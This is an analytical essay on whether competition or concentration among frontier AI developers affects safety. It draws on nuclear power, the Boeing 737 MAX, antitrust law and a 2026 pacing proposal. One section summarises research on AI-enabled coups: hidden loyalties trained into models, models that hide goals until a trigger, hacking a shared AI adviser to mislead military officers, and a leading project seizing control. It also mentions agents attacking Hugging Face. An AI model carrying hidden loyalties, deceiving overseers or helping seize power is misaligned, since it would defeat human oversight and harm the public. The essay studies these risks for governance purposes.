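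The two worst accidents at nuclear power stations also happened without much competition. The Soviet state ran Chernobyl, where a reactor exploded in 1986. The company that ran Fukushima, where three reactors melted down in 2011, dominated electricity supply in its region. This is weak evidence against monopoly because states and protected utilities have run most of the world's reactors, so they would probably have had most of the accidents even if monopoly didn't make accidents more likely.

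#### Small accidents and large ones

Hausman acknowledges that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so she has to assume that it falls when small accidents do. As with the space shuttle's early flights, a good record is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a regulated reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe each year, and that competition doubles it. Fifty reactors running for ten years would have no catastrophe with probability

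$$0.9999^{500}\approx 95\% \text{ under regulation}, \qquad 0.9998^{500}\approx 90\% \text{ under competition}$$

Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be very likely in both cases, so no study of those years could detect that the danger had doubled.

Hausman also warns that her result depends on a strong regulator, because the threat of a shutdown works only if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order one. Without that threat, a company would weigh the cost of maintenance against the small share of a catastrophe's cost that it would have to pay. She adds that the owner of a reactor about to close permanently may skip repairs because it has few future profits to protect, which is the same reasoning as Keeley's argument about bank charters.

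American reactor operators also watch one another, through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a non-profit they set up to inspect their plants after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. An accident at one plant could turn the public and regulators against all of them, and no operator won the market by starting its reactor first. AI developers face the same shared risk from an accident, but one of them could win the market by releasing a system first.

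The nuclear evidence is most relevant to AI systems already in use. A company that earns millions of dollars an hour from a model has good reason to prevent faults that would force it to switch the model off, but much less reason to delay a new model that is not earning anything yet.

### Airlines and the Boeing 737 MAX

Competition might also reduce safety by leaving companies too poor to pay for it. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) examined 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines later had more accidents and near-accidents, particularly the smaller ones. This is a reason to worry about price wars, although poor management could cause both low profits and accidents.

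Despite these worries, American airlines' accident rate continued to fall after the government deregulated fares and routes in 1978. Better aircraft and air traffic control surely contributed, so the trend does not prove that competition was harmless, only that other improvements outweighed any harm. Few leading AI developers are as short of money for safety as a struggling airline might be, but one that falls behind and loses its investors could be more dangerous.

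Airlines buy most of their large aircraft from two companies, so people on both sides of the argument about concentration use the Boeing 737 MAX as an example.

In December 2010, Boeing's rival Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its most popular aircraft with engines that used less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new design. In July 2011, American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, agreed to buy hundreds of Airbus aircraft. Boeing quickly decided to put larger engines on the 737, which had first flown in 1967, because this would be faster and cheaper than developing a new aircraft.

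The new engines changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, and the final version relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to fly the MAX without simulator training, which would have been expensive for airlines. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the training was required. Many pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

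Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

#### What each side takes from the case

People who blame competition have strong evidence. Investigators for the Democratic majority on the US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo had led Boeing to cut costs, keep to its schedule and avoid slowing production. Without Airbus, Boeing could have designed a new aircraft at its own pace or gone on selling the older 737.

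People who blame concentration point out that an airline that distrusted Boeing could turn only to Airbus, which already had years of orders to fill. A third manufacturer might have let more customers leave, which would have given Boeing more reason to protect its reputation. Some critics also trace the company's emphasis on cost to its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, another aircraft maker.

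Both accounts could be right, because a duopoly can put a company under strong pressure to match its rival while giving customers little opportunity to leave. Boeing had to respond quickly to the A320neo or lose a generation of sales. But once airlines had ordered the MAX and trained their staff for it, switching was slow and expensive. A third manufacturer would have made switching easier but might also have intensified the race, so the case does not show whether having one would have prevented the crashes.

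The House investigators also blamed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the aircraft. Those employees were judging an aircraft whose delay would hurt their employer. A stricter regulator could have required a second sensor or simulator training however many competitors Boeing had.

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days of the second crash. It stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months, and the crisis cost Boeing around $20 billion. The market and regulators punished Boeing, but only after two crashes that the prospect of punishment had not been enough to prevent.

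Like Boeing and Airbus, OpenAI and Anthropic each have to respond or lose customers when the other announces a much better model. Businesses that have built their software around one AI model cannot all switch immediately, but switching is still much easier than replacing a fleet of aircraft. AI customers could therefore leave a careless company sooner, provided that a more careful one exists.

### Which AI decisions resemble which industries?

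No single industry is a good guide to frontier AI as a whole, because developers make several kinds of decisions, and competition may affect each kind differently.

| AI decision | Closest case | Important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Making a model reliable in everyday use | English hospitals after 2006 | AI companies choose their own prices |
| Preparing for dangers that customers cannot see | English hospitals in the 1990s | Much of the harm would fall on people who are not customers |
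| Hiring an outside organisation to test a model | Credit ratings and emissions tests | Few organisations can test a frontier model well |
| Risking the company on a dangerous system | Banks | A government can rescue depositors but may be unable to reverse the harm |
| Announcing or releasing a breakthrough first | Protein structures | A later team may be unable to repair the damage |
| Keeping a profitable system running safely | Nuclear reactors | American law does not require a licence to run a frontier model |
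| Answering a rival's better product | Boeing 737 MAX | AI companies can release a new model within weeks rather than years |

The table suggests that competition can improve some of a company's decisions while making others worse. A developer facing strong competition might improve its model's medical advice, but also choose a lenient tester and release its next system earlier. A merger might make all three less likely, including the better medical advice.

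Where competition seems to have gone well, a government also regulated the competitors heavily. The NHS set hospitals' prices and published their results, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a dangerous reactor. These cases are evidence for competition under particular rules. Such rules would be harder to write for AI, because researchers have no test for hidden dangerous abilities that is as widely accepted as doctors' definition of a death from a heart attack.

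All of the comparisons also fail in one respect, because none of these industries risked an accident that would be both global and irreversible. The 2008 financial crisis spread around the world, but governments rescued banks and economies recovered. Chernobyl made land uninhabitable for generations, but most of the world carried on much as before. In each industry, people survived the mistakes, investigated them and changed the rules, and researchers could then compare how often different arrangements failed.

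An industry that can learn from its accidents can tolerate some bad decisions while it finds out which rules work. If recovery from the first major AI accident were impossible, developers would have to choose safe rules without that experience, and market competition could not penalise the company responsible. This strengthens the case for caution but does not necessarily favour a single developer, because a monopolist could not learn from the accident either.

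## Does concentration weaken outside checks on developers?

In most of the industries above, regulators, courts and investigators eventually corrected companies' mistakes. They can do this only if the companies don't have too much influence over them. With fewer frontier developers, each would be easier to inspect but might be harder to overrule.

### Money and political power

In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, Zingales (2017) warns of a "Medici vicious circle", named after the banking family that ruled Florence. A company uses its profits to gain political influence, then uses that influence to hold back competitors and earn more. He argues that market power makes a company both more able and more eager to do this. Officials will believe a dominant company's hints about future jobs because they expect it to last, and the hints matter more if few other employers need the officials'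 skills. The company also has larger profits to protect from hostile politicians.

His most extreme example is the East India Company, which began in 1600 with a trading monopoly meant to last 15 years. When Parliament chartered a competitor, some of the company's shareholders bought enough of the competitor's shares to force a merger. The company also lent the Treasury £3.2 million and repeatedly bribed politicians, and it kept at least part of its monopoly for 233 years.

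Zingales thinks lobbying budgets are a poor measure of influence. Google spent $16 million on lobbying in 2014, only 0.02 per cent of its revenue. He prefers to look at results, and cites a study by Thomas Lambert that found regulators were 44.7 per cent less likely to act against banks that lobbied. Those banks may have differed from the others in ways the study didn't account for, so lobbying may not explain the whole gap.

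Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024), in *Political Power and Market Power*, explain why a merger might lead to more lobbying. In one numerical example from their model, a rule that keeps out foreign products would raise each of two firms' profits from 16 to 25, a combined gain of 18. If the firms merged first, the rule would raise their profit from 36 to 56.25, a gain of 20.25. The merged firm gains more because two separate firms would lose some of the benefit by competing with each other.

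Cowgill and colleagues studied mergers among American listed companies from 1999 to 2017, comparing the merging firms' combined spending on lobbying and campaign contributions before and after each merger. Lobbying spending rose by $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year after the average merger, or 15 to 35 per cent. It rose more when the firms were large or in the same industry. Campaign contributions also seemed to rise, but not in every version of the analysis.

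The researchers found little sign of extra lobbying spending before the merger, which suggests that the firms weren't just lobbying to get it approved. They also got similar results from economy-wide waves of mergers, which one firm's political plans are unlikely to have caused. The main contrary evidence comes from McCarty and Shahshahani, who found no strong relationship between how concentrated an industry is and how concentrated its lobbying is. None of this evidence shows whether the extra lobbying worked. In a VoxEU column, Cowgill and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could consider lobbying power when they review mergers.

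### AI companies and the laws that bind them

AI developers' political spending has grown quickly. OpenAI spent $260,000 on lobbying in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and roughly $3 million in 2025, according to federal disclosures. Much larger sums go to elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that backs candidates who favour light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its donors include OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. That gift was more than a hundred times Cowgill and colleagues' largest estimate of the half-yearly increase in lobbying for an average merger.

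The developers often want different laws. In 2025, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI urged the governor to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead. The governor signed the bill. When Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, Anthropic's chief executive publicly opposed it, whereas OpenAI had asked the federal government for relief from state rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

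Anthropic's support probably did not decide either outcome, but made it harder to claim that no developer could accept the rules. Zingales expects competition to bring this benefit because firms with conflicting interests weaken one another's influence. A merged OpenAI and Anthropic would have taken a single position. The benefit disappears when all developers want the same thing, such as weaker liability.

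Regulators also depend on developers for access and expertise. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test frontier models mostly under voluntary agreements, so a developer could withdraw. Many of the people who can run such tests come from the same few companies. Geoffrey Irving, for example, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before the British institute recruited him to lead research. Former employees may be very good at finding what a company would prefer to hide. But if only one developer existed, a tester who criticised it might be giving up any later career in frontier AI development.

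### Why a few companies may be easier to control

A regulator with 60 inspectors can send 30 to each of two developers, but only two to each of 30 developers. With fewer developers, the regulator also has fewer data centres to watch and can trace an accident to its source more easily. It has no practical way to inspect everyone who downloads an open-weight model.

Large developers can also pay for more of the harm they cause. Suppose five developers are worth $200 billion each and one causes a disaster costing $1 trillion. A court could collect at most $200 billion from it. If all five had merged into a company worth $1 trillion, the court could in principle collect the full amount, so the company would have more reason to prevent the disaster.

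This advantage lasts only while governments are willing to use their powers. The United States has capped nuclear operators' liability since 1957, partly because companies would not build reactors without a limit. A government that depended on one AI developer might offer it similar protection, or hesitate to suspend its model. A threat to close one of five developers is much more believable than a threat to close the only one. With several developers, a regulator can also compare their answers, and may find that one is already running a test that another claims is impossible.

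A moderate number of developers therefore seems easiest to control, because the government can inspect each one closely and still have others if it shuts one down. A government-run project would be harder to check than a company. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a government can watch a private developer and take it over if it becomes too powerful, but nobody inside the country has the same power over a project that the government leads.

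### How a small group could use AI to seize power

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, take over a country, including an established democracy. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They describe three ways such systems would make a coup easier.

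#### Loyal AI workers

Dictators need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. In 1973, the two most senior officials at the US Department of Justice left their posts rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. AI systems could replace such people and obey one leader. Davidson and colleagues imagine a military that trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first.

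The number of developers matters less for outside checks than what governments buy and what rules they set. If a government's robots came from several suppliers with different safeguards, it would be harder to give them all the same illegal order. But competition also makes it easier for a government to turn to another supplier when one refuses. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department moved to exclude Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. OpenAI said its agreement kept similar limits, but another supplier might not insist on any.

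#### Hidden loyalties

A developer's chief executive could order the AI systems that do its research to make the next model secretly loyal to him or her. That model could pass the loyalty on to its successors until one of them controlled weapons. Researchers have already trained simple models that hide a goal until a trigger appears, but nobody has demonstrated a hidden loyalty that adapts to new situations. Inserting one into a leading model today would take many skilled people, any of whom might expose it, but this protection weakens as AI takes over their work.

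Rival developers are especially useful against hidden loyalties in AI systems. If several developers have similar technology, each can examine the others' systems, and a military can use one company's AI to monitor another's. If there were only one project, its auditors would probably have weaker AI than it did. If they used the project's own models for the audit, those models might share the hidden loyalty.

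Having many weapons makers would not help if they all used one developer's AI to design their products. Davidson and colleagues therefore want militaries to use AI from several independent developers for design as well as for operation.

#### Exclusive access

The people in charge of a leading developer could also keep its best systems for themselves. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 a company could run millions or billions of AI workers, if each needed about as much computation as a human brain. A small group could use such a workforce to plan a political takeover, hack the military's robots or secretly build its own weapons. The estimate is speculative, and the need for factories, materials and testing could slow a secret arms programme far more than a shortage of researchers would.

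The number of developers matters most here, because a single project could keep its best models to itself without losing customers to a rival. But competing companies also hold back dangerous models for safety reasons, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, which leaves fewer people with access. Davidson and colleagues suggest sharing such capabilities with auditors, safety institutes and legislators from all the main parties, and having several of these groups monitor how the capabilities are used. This would make it harder for insiders to gain an overwhelming advantage, and it would avoid giving hacking tools to everybody.

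### Would rivals stop an attempt?

Rivals can stop a takeover only if they notice it in time and are strong enough to resist. Both conditions could fail if one developer pulled far ahead.

At today's pace, a developer seven weeks behind the leader can soon catch up. If AI systems doing AI research made progress ten times as fast, the leader would advance as much in seven weeks as it does in 16 months now. The follower might speed up just as much seven weeks later, but by then the leader might already have hacked the follower's systems or taken control of its chips.

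*AGI and World Government*, which Forethought presents as unfinished work, describes an extreme version of this possibility. If progress were fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, able to disarm other countries and stop anyone else from building a similar system. Whether this could happen depends on how fast progress becomes, how long it lasts and how far the project can get without outside suppliers. A developer that still needed new chips from Taiwan would be much easier to stop than one that already had enough computers.

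According to the note, other countries could still restrain a national project by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. A coalition of governments would be harder to restrain from outside, but its members could oppose any member that became authoritarian. Countries left out might attack the project or steal its models before it succeeded, so the note also recommends promising them a share of the benefits and respect for their sovereignty.

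More developers also means more leaders who might attempt a takeover. Suppose the head of each developer has a 2 per cent chance of trying, and an attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success if there are no rivals. With a single developer, the risk of a successful takeover is then 1 per cent. With five, the chance that at least one leader tries rises to almost 10 per cent. Five developers would be safer than one only if rivals cut an attempt's chance of success from 50 per cent to below about 10 per cent.

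Rivals could plausibly reduce it that much when developers are close in ability, but not when one is far ahead. The comparison also assumes that every leader is equally likely to try, but a single project might attract the most ambitious people.

Rivals are an effective check only if somebody acts before one developer gains a decisive lead. To make that possible, Davidson and colleagues want developers to report the capabilities of their models, including those they use only internally.

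### When everyone depends on one model

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and delaying hospital treatment around the world. If hospitals, banks and power companies all relied on one AI model, a bad update to it could disrupt them all at once. A wrong answer could be worse than a crash, because people might keep using it.

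The danger is greater if somebody deliberately controls the model. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, most of a country's officers use the same AI adviser. A few plotters hack it and make it tell the officers that a coup already has broad military support. Officers who might have resisted together each conclude that they would be resisting alone.

A developer can also use others' dependence on its AI to gain political power. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a worst case in which governments exempt AI companies from ordinary rules to speed up growth, and the companies take over much of the economy and ally with security agencies. They could then punish a country or a company by cutting off its access to AI. Carvalho considers this unlikely and says it depends on how hard it is to catch up with the leaders. Open-weight models a few months behind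 would reduce the threat if users could switch to them.

Buying from several suppliers protects a customer only if the customer can change models quickly and the alternatives do not share the same faults. Models from different companies often do share faults. Several developers could also depend on one cloud provider, whose failure would stop all their models at once.

### One well-guarded project or several weaker ones?

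A thief who wants a frontier model has to break into only one developer. Suppose each of four developers has a 5 per cent chance of having its best model stolen in a year, and that thefts are independent. The table compares this case with others, again using invented numbers.

| Arrangement | Yearly chance of theft from each project | Chance that at least one model is stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Four developers with present security | 5% | 18.5% |
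| Four developers that meet a strict government standard | 1% | 3.9% |
| One project that meets the same standard | 1% | 1% |
| One project that meets it but attracts stronger attacks | 4% | 4% |

If governments can secure four developers as well as one, most of the improvement in security comes from the stricter standard rather than the merger. Whether a merger helps further depends on how much harder thieves would try to steal from a single project. Forethought adds that attacks on a single project might also start earlier, before its defences were ready. However, a government may find it too expensive to secure four developers to the standard of one, although better security technology would reduce the cost.

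The chance of theft is also an incomplete measure, because some stolen models may be more valuable than others. A thief who robs the weakest of four developers gets an inferior model, while one who robs a single project gets the best in the country. A merger could therefore make theft rarer but more harmful. The harm also depends on how long the thief would otherwise have waited for a similarly capable open-weight model, which may be only a few months.

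Strong defences against foreign spies may do little against the project's own leaders. Davidson and colleagues want security that even the most senior insiders cannot bypass, such as a rule that several people must approve access to a model without safeguards. They also suggest recording a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so that outsiders can detect later changes.

The comparison changes if attackers want to tamper with a model rather than steal it. A foreign agent who planted a hidden loyalty in a single project's AI could affect every hospital, ministry and weapon that used it. With four independent developers, the agent would have to corrupt all four to have the same effect, and any of the others might notice the first attempt. If each had a 5 per cent chance of missing the tampering, independently of the others, all four would miss it about once in 160,000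 cases. They would be much more likely to all miss it if their security systems were similar, but several developers would still be safer against this kind of attack, even if one project were better at preventing theft.

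## Can rival developers agree on safety without forming a cartel?

Separate developers can check one another, but in most of the models above they also race. A common rule could slow them all down without a merger. But a cartel is also a group of rivals following a common rule, usually to raise prices or limit output, and American law makes no general exception for good intentions.

### Amodei's pacing proposal

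In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Dario Amodei called for such a rule in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wants developers to keep training models, but slowly enough to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm it. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn from them how a powerful AI might deceive people or escape control. He believes researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The essay links to an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*.

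The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, much the same access as its own employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
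3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of ambition for an agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

Anthropic promised to take the first step alone, but the second step raises antitrust problems. Developers might agree, in an example from the law firm Holland & Knight, that if a model can break into software at a certain rate, its developer must pass particular safety tests before training it further or releasing it. Developers might also agree to limit the computing power they use for training, or the use of AI to improve AI.

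Amodei wanted the US government to mediate safety talks between rival developers or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). With a waiver, officials would not have to take part in the talks.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed variations of the proposal within hours, according to Miller (2026). Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. He welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements, but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before starting work.

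Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he later added that research was unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them is a much weaker idea than Amodei's, because it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test.

### What American law allows

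Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court applies the ban only to unreasonable restraints.

A court would first ask whether the developers had agreed to anything. Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not cover a company that slows down on its own, even if it hopes its rivals will follow. So OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators do not violate Section 1 if each company decided independently.

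If there was an agreement, the court would ask what kind it was. Some kinds, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are typically illegal "per se", meaning courts condemn them without asking whether they did any harm in the particular case. For most other agreements, courts use the "rule of reason" and weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. Holland & Knight consider the choice between these tests decisive for a pacing agreement. A promise to slow down together could count as a limit on output, since customers would get less capable AI than competition would have given them.

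Developers may not be able to defend an agreement by saying that it protects the public. In 1978, the Supreme Court considered a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that stopped members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider whether this was true, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and engineers could not overrule it. Developers who say that competition itself makes AI dangerous would be making nearly the same argument.

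#### Restrictions that a joint project needs

The developers' best defence would be that the restriction is ancillary, meaning that a legitimate joint project could not work without it. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic build a joint test for dangerous hacking skills. They could agree not to train their models on the questions, because doing so would make the test worthless. They could perhaps also agree to hold back new models for the two weeks that the test takes. An agreement not to train a larger model for six months would be much harder to defend, because the test works without it.

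An ancillary restriction still has to pass the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show that the restriction harms competition. The companies can then point to its benefits for competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a milder restriction would have achieved the same benefits. A lower risk of catastrophe is not obviously a benefit for competition, so the companies would have a better chance arguing that joint testing lets customers buy AI they can trust.

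The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research projects some extra protection under antitrust law. Courts must judge such projects by the rule of reason. If the members notify the government in time, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. But the Act generally does not protect an agreement that restricts the members' other research, except to keep information confidential. It could therefore protect developers who build a safety test together, but probably not an agreement to limit how fast each improves its own models.

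Tripled damages can make an illegal agreement expensive for the companies even if each customer loses little. If the agreement cost each of 20 million subscribers $2 a month for a year, the total loss would be $480 million and the companies would owe $1.44 billion.

### The carmakers who agreed not to be too clean

European competition law also applies to agreements about technology, and one case shows why courts are right to be suspicious of them. In July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. For more than five years, the two companies and Daimler, the maker of Mercedes-Benz cars, had discussed how to clean diesel exhaust. All three used AdBlue, a liquid that helps turn harmful nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. A larger AdBlue tank lets a car clean its exhaust better but takes up more space.

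The companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. Each also learned that the others did not plan to clean exhaust much better than the law required, so none had to worry that a rival would advertise a cleaner car. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel.

AI developers could use safety talks in the same way. They might agree that two weeks of testing is enough, so that no company embarrasses the others by testing for two months. This would end the competition over safety that Amodei hopes to encourage, and outsiders might mistake the agreement for progress.

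The Commission accepted some of the carmakers' cooperation, such as a common design for the AdBlue filler neck and discussions of the liquid's quality, but punished them for limiting how clean a car could be. A common minimum for AI safety would be much less worrying, as long as each developer remained free to do more. A limit on the speed of AI development is harder to classify because it sets a minimum for caution and a maximum for capability, and customers may want both.

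### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (Musk's company, also known as xAI) and Google in federal court in northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

The plaintiffs claim that the companies largely made their agreement on 12 September, when the other three companies' leaders publicly supported Amodei. They argue that slower progress makes a subscription less valuable. They do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Nick Rowley, their lead lawyer, says AI could kill everyone if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

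Proving an agreement will probably be the hardest part of the case. "Dario is right" is an opinion about an essay, and Altman's only specific promise was to admit evaluators, which does not limit what OpenAI can sell. The plaintiffs can cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that he knew the talks might be illegal, but Anthropic can reply that a company asking for permission has not yet made the deal.

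The plaintiffs must also show that the alleged agreement harmed them. OpenAI had already paused some of its training in August for its own reasons, so a later delay might not have resulted from a deal with Anthropic. A court would have to estimate how good ChatGPT would have been without the agreement, and then how much less a subscription was worth because of it. The case would be much stronger if the companies' private messages contained promises to slow down together.

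SpaceXAI tried to separate its case from those of the other companies and move it to private arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this in October (Koenig, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, 2026). By 16 November, the judge had refused to allow the separation, according to Mathur-Ashton's *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (2026). The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the companies had broken the law.

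### Would pacing protect the leaders?

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and suggest a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. They have a good legal argument, because much useful cooperation needs no exemption. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without one. The case for an exemption is strongest for a joint limit on development speed, which is also the kind of agreement competition authorities have most reason to distrust.

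The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the broadest case against the plan. It argues that only large companies could afford to comply with the regulations, and that the leaders could spend less on training without worrying that a more ambitious rival would overtake them. It also defends open-weight models. Hugging Face used one, GLM, to analyse the attack on its systems because safeguards prevented Anthropic's models from helping.

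The argument about savings is plausible, but it applies to sensible safety agreements as well as cartels. In a race to the bottom, developers would earn more if they all slowed down, and the public might be safer too. Higher profits are a reason to examine the agreement closely, but they do not prove that the danger is invented.

The American Conservative also compares the evaluators to laws that railway cartels lobbied for in the nineteenth century, which made each company publish its rates so that none could secretly offer customers a discount. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two developers can more easily hold back when each sees what the other is doing. Two railways can more easily keep prices high for the same reason. Evaluators should therefore be able to report a company's dangerous experiments without telling its rivals about its prices or product plans.

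Evaluators may also depend too much on the companies they examine. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. An evaluator that earns $200 million a year from one company has the same reason to be lenient as the garages that tested their own customers' cars.

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made a similar accusation in October 2025, almost a year before Amodei's essay. He wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks thought the resulting state laws were harming start-ups. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, takes the danger of a commercial race more seriously, but points out that Anthropic is winning it and questions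 whether the industry should police itself.

The worry that companies will use safety rules against newcomers has good precedent. In 1980, American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential fire-safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic, and they won by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the antitrust laws applied to this campaign.

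Whether pacing protects the leaders depends on how the rule works. In June, OpenAI and Anthropic were about 6 points ahead of Google on Epoch AI's index. If no developer could improve by more than 8 points a year, Google could not catch up as long as the leaders improved by the full 8. But if every developer had to stop at 165 points until it met a safety standard, the leaders would reach the limit first and Google could close the gap. A rule based on dangerous capabilities therefore favours the leaders less than a limit on each company's rate of improvement. It could still favour them if they wrote the safety standard to suit their own methods.

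### Safe harbours and government rules

Felstead argues that fear of antitrust law can prevent useful cooperation even when it would be legal. A company's lawyers have little to gain from approving a meeting with a rival and a lot to lose if somebody sues. He therefore wants regulators to publish clearer guidance and Congress to consider safe harbours, which are legal protections for particular kinds of conduct. He would model these protections on existing laws for sharing information and doing joint research.

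The United States has made antitrust exceptions before. A 2015 law protected companies from antitrust claims when they shared information about cyber threats with one another. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government let medical equipment suppliers coordinate under its supervision. A safe harbour for AI could likewise cover accident reports and testing methods. A joint pause would need more safeguards, such as official approval, a fixed end date and a public explanation. The safe harbour should not cover agreements on prices or customers, or agreements that limit how careful a company may be.

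Congress could also set the rule itself. Developers that obey a law have not agreed with one another to restrain trade, so Section 1 would not be an obstacle. They could also lobby for the law together, because the Supreme Court generally protects joint requests to government. Amodei considers regulation the most effective way to slow the industry, since it also binds companies that refuse to cooperate. A law could bind Meta, for example, whose chief executive sees no need for a joint slowdown. But passing a law takes time, so Amodei wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

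#### Amodei's outline for a law

On 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline for federal legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks of training a model, using it internally and releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and evaluators would work inside each company. Under certain conditions, training or use of a model could also be blocked if its capabilities passed a limit without a matching improvement in safeguards.

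The outline also includes a waiting period before a more capable model can help build its successors. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days. Suppose that a developer needs 180 days to build each generation of models and can do nothing useful while it waits. The waiting period would then slow progress by 25 to 33 per cent. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

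Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own, which would slow progress by about 7 per cent on the same assumptions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen the wait. Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei says no safety incident caused the delay. The postponement is another example of a developer slowing down under competition. But the difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days suggests that Anthropic will accept much more delay if its rivals have to accept it too.

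Amodei wants the law to set a minimum that states can generally exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply. Anthropic's earlier lobbying does not fit this position well. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a draft bill leaked from the company would have replaced so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill. This supports the critics who fear that the leading companies will write the rules, although Amodei's public outline is stricter than they might have expected.

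Others think Anthropic's CEO asks for too little by calling for an AI slowdown. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

President Trump opposes binding rules and can veto any bill. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the next Senate. Even if they all voted for a bill, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks milder measures, such as making companies protect their model weights from theft, have a better chance.

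### Pledges, the White House Accord and a binding rule

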